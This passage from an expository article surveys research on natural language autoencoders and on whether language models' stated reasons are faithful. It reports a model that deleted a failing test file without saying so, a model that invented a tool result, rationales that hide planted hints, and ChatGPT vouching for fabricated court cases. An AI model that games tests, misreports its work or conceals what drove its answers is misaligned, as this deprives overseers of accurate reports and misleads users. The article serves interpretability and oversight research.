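The agents with NLAs still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, and they didn't find significantly more of the individual behaviours. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fake study, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later parts, and the NLA raised their success rate.

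### False claims and rules for reading

NLA descriptions contain many claims that anyone can check against the input, and a large share of them are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out such claims and judge them. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, whose FVE was 0.61, the proportions that held up were as follows, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which also reports later experiments on descriptions that are false from the start:

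| Type of claim | Example | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a particular Korean king | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a real collection of such records that the passage hadn't mentioned.

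The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score is somewhat related to truth. But among false claims, deleting those on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues from these results that the score rewards closeness to the activation, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. If the score strongly favoured true claims, training should have made false ones rarer, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

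From these results and their own practice, the researchers derive some rules for reading a description:

- Trust the general theme more than names, numbers and quotations.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, since recurring claims were more often true.
- Check whatever you can against the input.
- Confirm anything important with a different method.

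The first three rules are based on claims about the input, because the researchers could mark only those claims as true or false. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model was thinking. The fourth rule covers these claims, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that it is hardest to follow in the cases where it matters most. If a model has a hidden goal, there may be no record of that goal to check the description against.

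A case in the Mythos Preview system card shows how heavily an interpretation can depend on the second rule. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. In about 10 per cent of the transcript, the descriptions referred to a grader, with phrases such as "grading will check this". The model never wrote about grading. Anthropic looked for sparse autoencoder features that represented awareness of a grader and found none, but was inclined to trust the descriptions because so many of them referred to one.

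The descriptions may well be right. But the prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from passing the tests, so the verbalizer could have picked up the subject of grading from the input. The same verbalizer also produced every description, so if it misreads one activation, it is likely to misread similar ones in the same way. Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

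## When a description rebuilds the activation but is false

In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested what happens when an NLA is first trained on false summaries. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3 per cent of the claims in its descriptions were implausible.

### Practising on nonsense

Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. For the ordinary NLA, Claude summarised snippets of text. For the other, Claude had to identify the two or three features of a snippet that mattered most for predicting the next words, then write something related to them but entirely false. One snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The rest of the training was the same for both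 NLAs.

Zhang and Turner then gave both verbalizers activations from 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and compared each claim with the corresponding text. They call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows exactly what the activation represents.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's summaries, after practice | 0.61 | 0.33 |
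| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after practice | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims from the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLAs' reconstruction scores differ by 0.02, but their rates of plausible claims differ tenfold. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, takes this as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select descriptions readers can take at face value. The ordinary NLA is also worrying because reconstruction training cut its rate of plausible claims from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

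These figures come from one small, dated model and an automatic judge, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better. But the judge isn't the only reason for the low figures. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a different judge on the Qwen NLA that Anthropic released, and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 92.6 per cent of the NLA's claims.

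Reconstruction training removes some kinds of nonsense. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every practice summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first eighth of training. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries, that almost disappeared too. Descriptions have a length limit, and praise for Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. Training doesn't remove false claims that help the reconstructor do this.

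One way false descriptions could help the reconstructor is by including a few true details. Even when told to make everything up, Claude almost always quoted the snippet's last word correctly. The last paragraph of a description covers that word and matters far more to the score than the other paragraphs. An NLA trained only on these last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. If these details are the main reason false descriptions help, most of the score comes from information the reader could get from the end of the text.

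The other possibility is that the false claims are informative. Claude's false claims about arpilleras concerned villages, crafts and materials, and its false claims about a baking recipe would be different. A reconstructor can learn which false claims go with which texts.

A quick follow-up experiment first trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of analysing it, which it did badly. After reconstruction training, the verbalizer produced loose imitations of the text and reached an FVE of 0.67, the same as a new ordinary NLA trained for comparison. For a passage from Aristophanes about learning from enemies, it wrote a solemn paragraph about friendship and prudence. For a passage about paleo recipes, it wrote a rambling text about diets that correctly ended on "macaron".

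Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide a baseline for such scores in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a newer model, that was given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64.

### Identifying and describing

A cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it, and a false description can identify it too. If the attendant and the owner both believe that a navy coat is black, the owner can ask for "the black one" and still get the right coat back.

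Chalnev's descriptions passed a test of this kind, nearly always picking out the right activation from 1,000. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can close this gap. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" whenever it would have written "dog", and vice versa, and its reconstructor swaps the words back before reading:

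```
ordinary pair:  activation → "a dog" → rebuilt activation
swapped pair:   activation → "a cat" → read as "a dog" → rebuilt activation
```

The two swaps cancel out, so the rebuilt activation and every score based on it stay the same. But anyone who reads the swapped descriptions will get the animal wrong every time. The proof covers any consistent exchange of one text for another, so even a perfect score can't guarantee that a reader will learn anything true.

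The proof doesn't show that training leads to such codes. Anthropic's practice phase and its penalty for drifting from the practised style make a complete swap unlikely. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found partial codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, whose contents the experimenter knew exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. That dependence mostly disappeared with a reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output, though the reconstruction still depended on true claims.

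Codes probably aren't the main problem in the released NLAs. Denamganaï gave the Qwen NLA's descriptions to a Gemma NLA's reconstructor, which used them to tell true accounts from false ones as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. The results were mixed for Qwen's reconstructor with Gemma's descriptions.

A description written in plain English can also be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical example with two clauses. The first says that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, while the second says what the activation does, which is what a reader wants to know. But the second clause affects the score only through how it changes the rebuilt activation.

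Here are some invented numbers for an original activation of (0.80, 0.60):

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First clause only | (0.78, 0.62) | 0.0008 |
| Plus "the model is softening bad news" (true) | (0.79, 0.61) | 0.0002 |
| Plus "the model is guessing the reader's social class" (false) | (0.80, 0.61) | 0.0001 |

The false clause scores higher because its wording happens to give a closer reconstruction of the activation. Altering the activation could distinguish the three descriptions, since only the second leads to the right prediction about what the model will then do.

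In Anthropic's experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description altered the model's behaviour. According to the paper, such words matter because changing them points to a different region of activation space. Steering showed that this region influences the model, but the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a misleading word that pointed to the same region.

### Picking the true account from a line-up

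Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn from real descriptions. A language model wrote short, true accounts of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A judge model saw the NLA's description and had to pick the true account.

Some line-ups give themselves away, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions of the wrong conversation and subtracted what the judge could achieve with those:

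```
gain = score with the right description − score with a wrong one
       ---------------------------------------------------------
                   1 − score with a wrong one
```

The score is the share of rival accounts that rank below the true one. For Qwen, it was 0.563 with a wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, so the right description closed 12 per cent of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma, it closed about 25 per cent of the gap. A judge that read the conversation itself closed nearly 100 per cent.

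The same judge did well when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.857 with Qwen's descriptions, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation, but they were little help in telling a true account of it from a similar false one.

The activations may partly explain the weak result. Each came from a single token near the end of a conversation and may not have contained the details that distinguished the rivals. A simple probe on the activations gained only 17 per cent. The result for the conversation itself is also slightly inflated, because another judge had already used the conversation to remove ambiguous rivals.

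A second experiment avoids the first of these problems. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a hint such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint, which showed whether the hint had changed the answer. Probes could partly detect this change from the activation, scoring 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no method of reading them gained more than 8 per cent.

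This matters more than the line-ups because it concerns the cause of an answer, which people hope to learn from an NLA and can't look up in the text. The activations came from only one position, just before the answer, so descriptions from other positions might have mentioned the hint. But anyone who assumed that the hint had played no part because these descriptions left it out would often have been wrong.

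### Whose knowledge is in the description

A true description can also mislead people about where its content came from. If the activation shows only that the text is about Japan but the description mentions the yen, the verbalizer might have added that detail.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied this in two verbalizers older than NLAs: Patchscopes, which needs no special training, and LIT, which is trained to answer questions about activations. "Privileged information" means information that someone can get from inside a model but not from its inputs and outputs.

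Li and colleagues began with a test that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. In this test, the verbalizer answers factual questions, such as what a country's currency is, from the activations of a second model, the target. They added a baseline that read only the input text and the question. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the verbalizer LIT and the baseline both averaged 64 per cent, while the other verbalizer, Patchscopes, averaged 38. For a similar model from Mistral, the baseline beat both verbalizers. Success on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything from the target except what the target's input was.

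They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. So a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

To find out whether verbalizers really do this, Li and colleagues taught the target facts about invented people:

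- When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, LIT named the right country of origin 72 per cent of the time.
- When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. The verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned.
- When the names and the facts were both pure fantasy, neither verbalizer got anything right.

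They then reversed the experiment and taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A verbalizer that only reported the target's knowledge would have got nothing right, but LIT was correct on 12 to 45 per cent of questions, depending on the topic. Each question had few possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

These results don't carry over directly to NLAs, whose verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. Starting from a copy avoids a mismatch in knowledge, but it also makes the problem harder to detect, because facts the verbalizer supplies from its own knowledge will usually agree with facts it reads from the activation.

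Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence in the NLAs' favour. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. An NLA can therefore bring out something that the model doesn't report when asked. The information was still in the text, though, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The verbalizer might also have inferred the answer itself, because it had been through training that the original Qwen had not.

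### Checking claims one at a time

A score for a whole description doesn't show which of its claims contributed to the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore replaces one claim at a time with a false alternative and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. If it gets clearly worse, the claim counts as grounded.

Descriptions from the released Qwen NLA scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a test found that only about 2 per cent of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true figure is probably higher, because the test detected only 28 per cent of topics that the activations were known to contain. Even so, most of the specific claims contributed little to the reconstruction score.

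This test only reduces the circularity. It shows which claims the reconstruction score doesn't support, but a claim the score does support can still be false, as in the private codes. Using the test as a training target taught the verbalizer to restructure its sentences in ways that raised its reward, but a separate audit found no improvement.

### Training the model to be readable

The same paper proposes changing the model under study. During training, small added predictors must extract chosen facts from the model's activations, such as whether a certain word appeared recently, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to extract.

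In the artificial stories, new NLAs then described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44 per cent of the words that the verbalizer's descriptions attributed to the text actually appeared in it, compared with 6 per cent without the extra training. Any loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero.

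More importantly, a separate probe could now check the verbalizer. The probe ranked true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for an ordinary model. The paper also tested an adversary that inserted false words into descriptions, choosing those that hurt the reconstruction score least. The score lost most of its ability to detect the false words. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance for the ordinary model.

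This avoids the circularity, because the probe learns from facts about the text without using the description. But it works only for facts that someone listed in advance, and the probe had no advantage on words that weren't on the list. A developer who doesn't suspect a hidden goal can't list it. The method also shows only that information is present in the activations. Altering the activations that held the listed facts barely changed the model's behaviour, so a description could pass the probe's check and still be irrelevant to why the model acted as it did.

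### Rebuilding a range of activations

Lek and colleagues trained standard NLAs for three open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They suspect part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to guess a single activation.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). If the reconstructor outputs "right", the squared errors for the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. A true description, "horizontal", rules out up and down, but the errors for the remaining two are 0 and 4, which also average 2. None of the other three directions gives a lower average, so the description doesn't improve the reconstruction even though it is informative.

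An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the description and a blurred copy of the activation to the reconstructor, which must remove the blur. If the blurred copy is (0.5, 0.5), it is equally close to "right" and "up", and the word "horizontal" identifies the direction as "right". Repeating this with different amounts of blur rewards descriptions that narrow down the possibilities, even when they don't improve the best single guess.

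| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before for answering questions, and they were better written and less often wrong. But most of their claims still lacked support in the text. The method is less circular than before, but it is still circular because the reward still depends only on recovering the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that richer feedback of this kind doesn't guarantee that claims are supported or that they describe the model's mechanism.

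### Rewarding true statements

To discourage false descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 grade descriptions for accuracy during training and added the grade to the verbalizer's reward.

When Bazzani and Mossing used the accuracy mark throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague. An ordinary NLA described one university announcement as promoting a Korean club and lunches, and named the wrong universities. The NLA trained for accuracy described an event in a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". Bazzani and Mossing then used the accuracy mark only in a short final phase, after 500 rounds of ordinary training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

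The reward comes from outside the round trip, so it breaks the circle for claims about the text. It doesn't do this for claims about the model's inner state, because the judge couldn't check them and had instructions to ignore them in its scoring. Those claims may be as unreliable as before, and readers who find the rest of a description correct will be more inclined to believe them.

### Tests with an outside answer

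Bazzani and Mossing also built tests closer to what an auditor does, with correct answers that don't depend on the NLA. In one, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from a description whether the hint was responsible. Running the question again without the hint gave the correct verdict. In another, Qwen invented a result because a tool it needed was broken, and the judge looked in the descriptions for signs that Qwen represented the result as made up.

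Bazzani and Mossing followed several such tests through 12 training runs. Every score rose sharply during the first 100 rounds. After that, scores for the misleading hints stayed flat, and the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind an answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. Stopping training at the best reconstruction score would not produce the best NLA for these purposes.

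Tests like these avoid the circularity, but they evaluate an NLA as a whole, not a particular description. If an NLA is right about hints 70 per cent of the time, for example, a reader still doesn't know whether a given description is correct. The tests also need to be rebuilt for each new model. Opus 4.8 could identify the period of a book so well from the text that an NLA would add little.

Researchers can also test a description with new texts, as Tigges and colleagues did for single neurons. For a whole activation, a verbalizer could write a new text meant to put the model into the same state, and researchers could run the model on it and compare the activations. This would rule out private codes, because the original model would replace the reconstructor and doesn't adapt to the verbalizer. But a copy of the input would get a perfect score, and a new text that passed would show only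 that it has something in common with the input. Researchers would still have to identify what the two texts share and test that explanation.

### Treating descriptions as hypotheses

Anthropic's researchers answer most of these criticisms by saying that a description is a hypothesis, to be confirmed by other means. They never claimed that a good reconstruction proves a description true. A source of hypotheses can be useful even if it is often wrong. For example, descriptions of the Russian-language answers led the researchers to faulty training data.

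*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, which doubts that such means exist for hidden goals, suggests a routine check for claims about what an activation does. The reader edits the claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim, and the reader should mark it as unverified. If the activation does change, the reader steers the model with the difference between the two rebuilt versions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

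The check is easy to run, and a description can fail it, so it improves on the score. But it has the same weakness as the experiment that turned a rabbit into a mouse, because the edited words can steer the model even if the original claim was wrong. The check would be more convincing if the researchers also tried the edit on descriptions of unrelated activations and found a smaller effect.

How well the defenders' reply works in practice depends on how many hypotheses someone has to test. A person checking claims at random from Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA would need to check about 13 to find a plausible one. For the themes in Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6, they would need to check fewer than two. Both figures are for claims about the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes publishing the error rate for such claims with every NLA and treating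 it as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

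## Stated reasons, new questions, and whether prediction is enough

Most people who ask an AI system to explain itself get a rationale, meaning the reasons a language model writes out for its own answer. They never see an explanation based on the model's activations. The model may write the rationale afterwards, when someone asks why, or beforehand, as a "chain of thought" leading to the answer.

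A rationale almost always ends in the answer the model gave, but this doesn't show that the answer came from the rationale. If the model writes its reasons afterwards, the answer is already in the text it is continuing, and it can produce reasons for whatever that answer is. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the request may change the behaviour it is meant to explain.

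A model may not use the reasons it writes before its answer, though they look safer than reasons written afterwards. Suppose a model multiplies 14 by 6 and writes, "10 × 6 = 60 and 4 × 6 = 26, so the answer is 84." Those steps add up to 86, so the model must have got 84 some other way. If it had written 24 instead of 26, the steps would have been correct, but the 84 could still have come from somewhere else.

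Researchers test for this by damaging the rationale. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the right answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to see whether the rest of the text follows them, and links the result to task difficulty.

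Even when a chain of thought drives a model's answer, the model may leave that out of its later account. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning, which reliably changed the answers. With the most blatant insertions, Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, disclosed the influence in 1.0 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent.

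### Planting a hint

Nobody usually knows the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers plant one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those rationales acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that a suggestion from a supposed expert, for example, could change a model's answers without appearing in its chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which summarises their results, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Rationales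 that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and apparent care are not reasons to trust a rationale.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the rationales acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. It was 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent for hints presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

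DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Different judges can also give very different results for the same texts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search found an acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of rationales, while a language model that was asked whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint found one in 53.9 per cent. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), recommends reporting a range instead of a single figure.

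Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

In some cases where the model didn't acknowledge a hint, its answer may have moved to the hinted option by chance, so there was no influence to acknowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without, though at a setting that makes answers less random.

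The test is narrow, because a rationale that mentions the hint could still be false in other respects. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models often ignore such hints, in which case there is no influence for the rationale to disclose. Anthropic stopped using the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model's stated reasons can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model says yes to both "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", and gives a sensible argument each time. Both answers probably have a shared cause that neither argument mentions, such as a tendency to say yes.

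Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a subtler cue, the user's views. A model might have to discuss a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees after learning that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a tool the model was using. Among the answers that sided with the user, the researchers counted how often the rationale recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

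All 15 open models recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views, and less often when the cue came through a tool. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

However, the evidence that the cue caused the answers is weaker here than in the hint experiments. Each cue had an opposite version, and only 43 to 58 per cent of answers took the user's side. Models that ignored the cue would side with the user about as often. The researchers excluded cases where the model took a firm position without a cue, but a model with no firm position can still lean one way. Some rationales may therefore have failed to mention a decision to side with the user because the model never made one.

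### Exoplanations

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reasons a language model gives for its output aren't explanations. The model produces them by running again and predicting more words. It doesn't look up the weights or activations that produced the output, so the reasons aren't grounded in that process. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

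Sarkar illustrates the harm with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. Sarkar recommends that such systems state that they can't explain their own behaviour, then give arguments for and against the answer, which can still help a user think it through.

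Sarkar is right that nothing about this procedure makes a rationale true. The stronger claim, that a rationale *can't* reflect the process behind an answer, holds only if the model has no access to that process. A language model has some access while it continues the same text, because each new word draws on activations from the earlier ones. Training may also have taught it general facts about its own behaviour. We would need experiments to find out whether any of this makes its rationales accurate.

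### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In the loan example, the income explanation gained support by predicting decisions that the lender's model hadn't made yet. Mayne and colleagues test rationales in the same way. For example, they might give a model a description of a patient and ask whether the patient has heart disease. The model gives an answer and a rationale. A second model, the predictor, then predicts the first model's answer for a new patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It does this once without the rationale and then once with it.

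The predictor knows the original answer both times, so a rationale that merely leaks it earns nothing. To score, the rationale has to contain something that carries over to the new patient. The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that it delivers:

```
gain = accuracy with rationale − accuracy without
       ------------------------------------------
                1 − accuracy without
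```

If the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without the rationale and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 6/20, or 30 per cent.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. Rationales helped for every model, by 11 to 37 per cent. The gain averaged 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

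Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of rationales led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Most of the gain didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced each rationale with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer, the gain for Claude models fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent. Across the five model families, the replacement rationales gave 88 to 95 per cent of the original gain. The other model had no access to the first one's activations, so it could only have supplied sensible reasons for the answer.

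The remaining difference was small, but it appeared in all five families. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. They acknowledge in their summary that a model may have learned this in training instead of by observing its own reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rationales are useful for prediction, but much weaker evidence that they describe how the model reached its answer.

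Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied the same idea to unexpected behaviour, found mostly in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. After an AI agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

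The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The edits that did nothing were hard to rule out, because the agent had thought each of them worth trying. Opus 4.8 saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders, or models trained to answer questions about activations.

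None of the tools improved its predictions. They usually described both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the causal connection between them, which the task required. The autoencoders' written descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked. All three tools had previously helped to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so the result may not apply to planted behaviour.

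According to an appendix, the models' own explanations didn't help with these edits either. This limits how widely the positive result from Mayne and colleagues applies. Their questions listed only a handful of features, such as age and chest pain, so a rationale could help by naming the ones that mattered. A coding mistake caused by the names of two parameters is harder to foresee, even for the model that made it.

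Researchers can also train models to write rationales that make their behaviour easier to predict, using the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), by Hase and Potts. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A model that reports planted hints well hasn't necessarily become better at explaining anything else.

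### Testing the faithfulness tests

The many measures of faithfulness need testing themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests them on rationales whose faithfulness is known in advance. Zaman and Srivastava gave one copy of a model the false fact that the singer Rihanna is a lawyer, and another copy the false fact that she is a researcher. Both copies should say no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The rationale "No, she is a lawyer" is then faithful for the first copy but not for the second.

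A good measure should give the faithful rationale the higher score. Each pair counts as 1 if the measure does this, 0.5 if there is a tie and 0 otherwise, so a useless measure averages 0.5. These ranges cover two small models on three tasks. They exclude a fourth task because the models mostly did not adopt the false facts.

| Measure | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the rationale with dots and checks how far the answer's probability falls | 0.59–0.89 |
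| Early answering | Cuts the rationale short | 0.44–0.84 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts errors into the rationale | 0.40–0.61 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the rationale and checks that the answer's probability holds up | 0.39–0.56 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the rationale helps a reader predict the answer to the same question | 0.50–0.51 |

The last row is a small example of the circularity problem. Both rationales lead a reader to "no", so testing only the original question can't distinguish them. A changed question, such as whether Rihanna is a lawyer, could distinguish them because the two rationales lead to different answers.

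Filler tokens did best, but only when the researchers measured the change in probability. On the fact-checking task, one model scored 0.83 with that measure and 0.50 when they recorded only whether the answer changed. Early answering often cuts the text off mid-sentence, which may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The researchers mostly supplied the false facts in the prompt and wrote the rationales themselves, so the scores may be different when a model uses knowledge from training or writes its own reasons.

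All of these measures use only a model's text and its answers. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compares rationales with activations instead. In one task, a model has to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. It can do this by identifying Ingmar Bergman and then recalling that he was Swedish. A second model picks out the director named in the rationale, and the verbalizer Patchscopes turns activations from the original question into text. The rationale counts as faithful if the same name appears in that text.

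When the model answered correctly, the name appeared 48 per cent of the time with the smallest Gemma model tested and 69 per cent with the largest. If the name is missing, the model may have used a shortcut from *Persona* to Sweden, or Patchscopes may have missed the name. Finding the name is evidence that the activations contain it, but not that it caused the answer, and verbalizers sometimes supply facts from their own knowledge.

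The second task, sorting news articles and legal documents, gives causal evidence. For each concept in the rationale, Bhan and colleagues remove its direction from the activations and check whether the answer's probability changes. It changed for 96 per cent of the concepts cited for news articles that Gemma-2-9B sorted correctly, and for 56 per cent of those cited for legal documents.

This score covers only the concepts a rationale mentions. If a hint changed the answer but the rationale cited only three minor, real influences, the rationale would still score 100 per cent. NeuroFaith is therefore best at finding reasons that the model invented, while the hint experiments find reasons that it left out.

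### Whether an explanation must describe the mechanism

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's stated reasons improved predictions of its behaviour, although someone else's guess at those reasons could have produced most of the improvement. People disagree about whether this makes the stated reasons good explanations.

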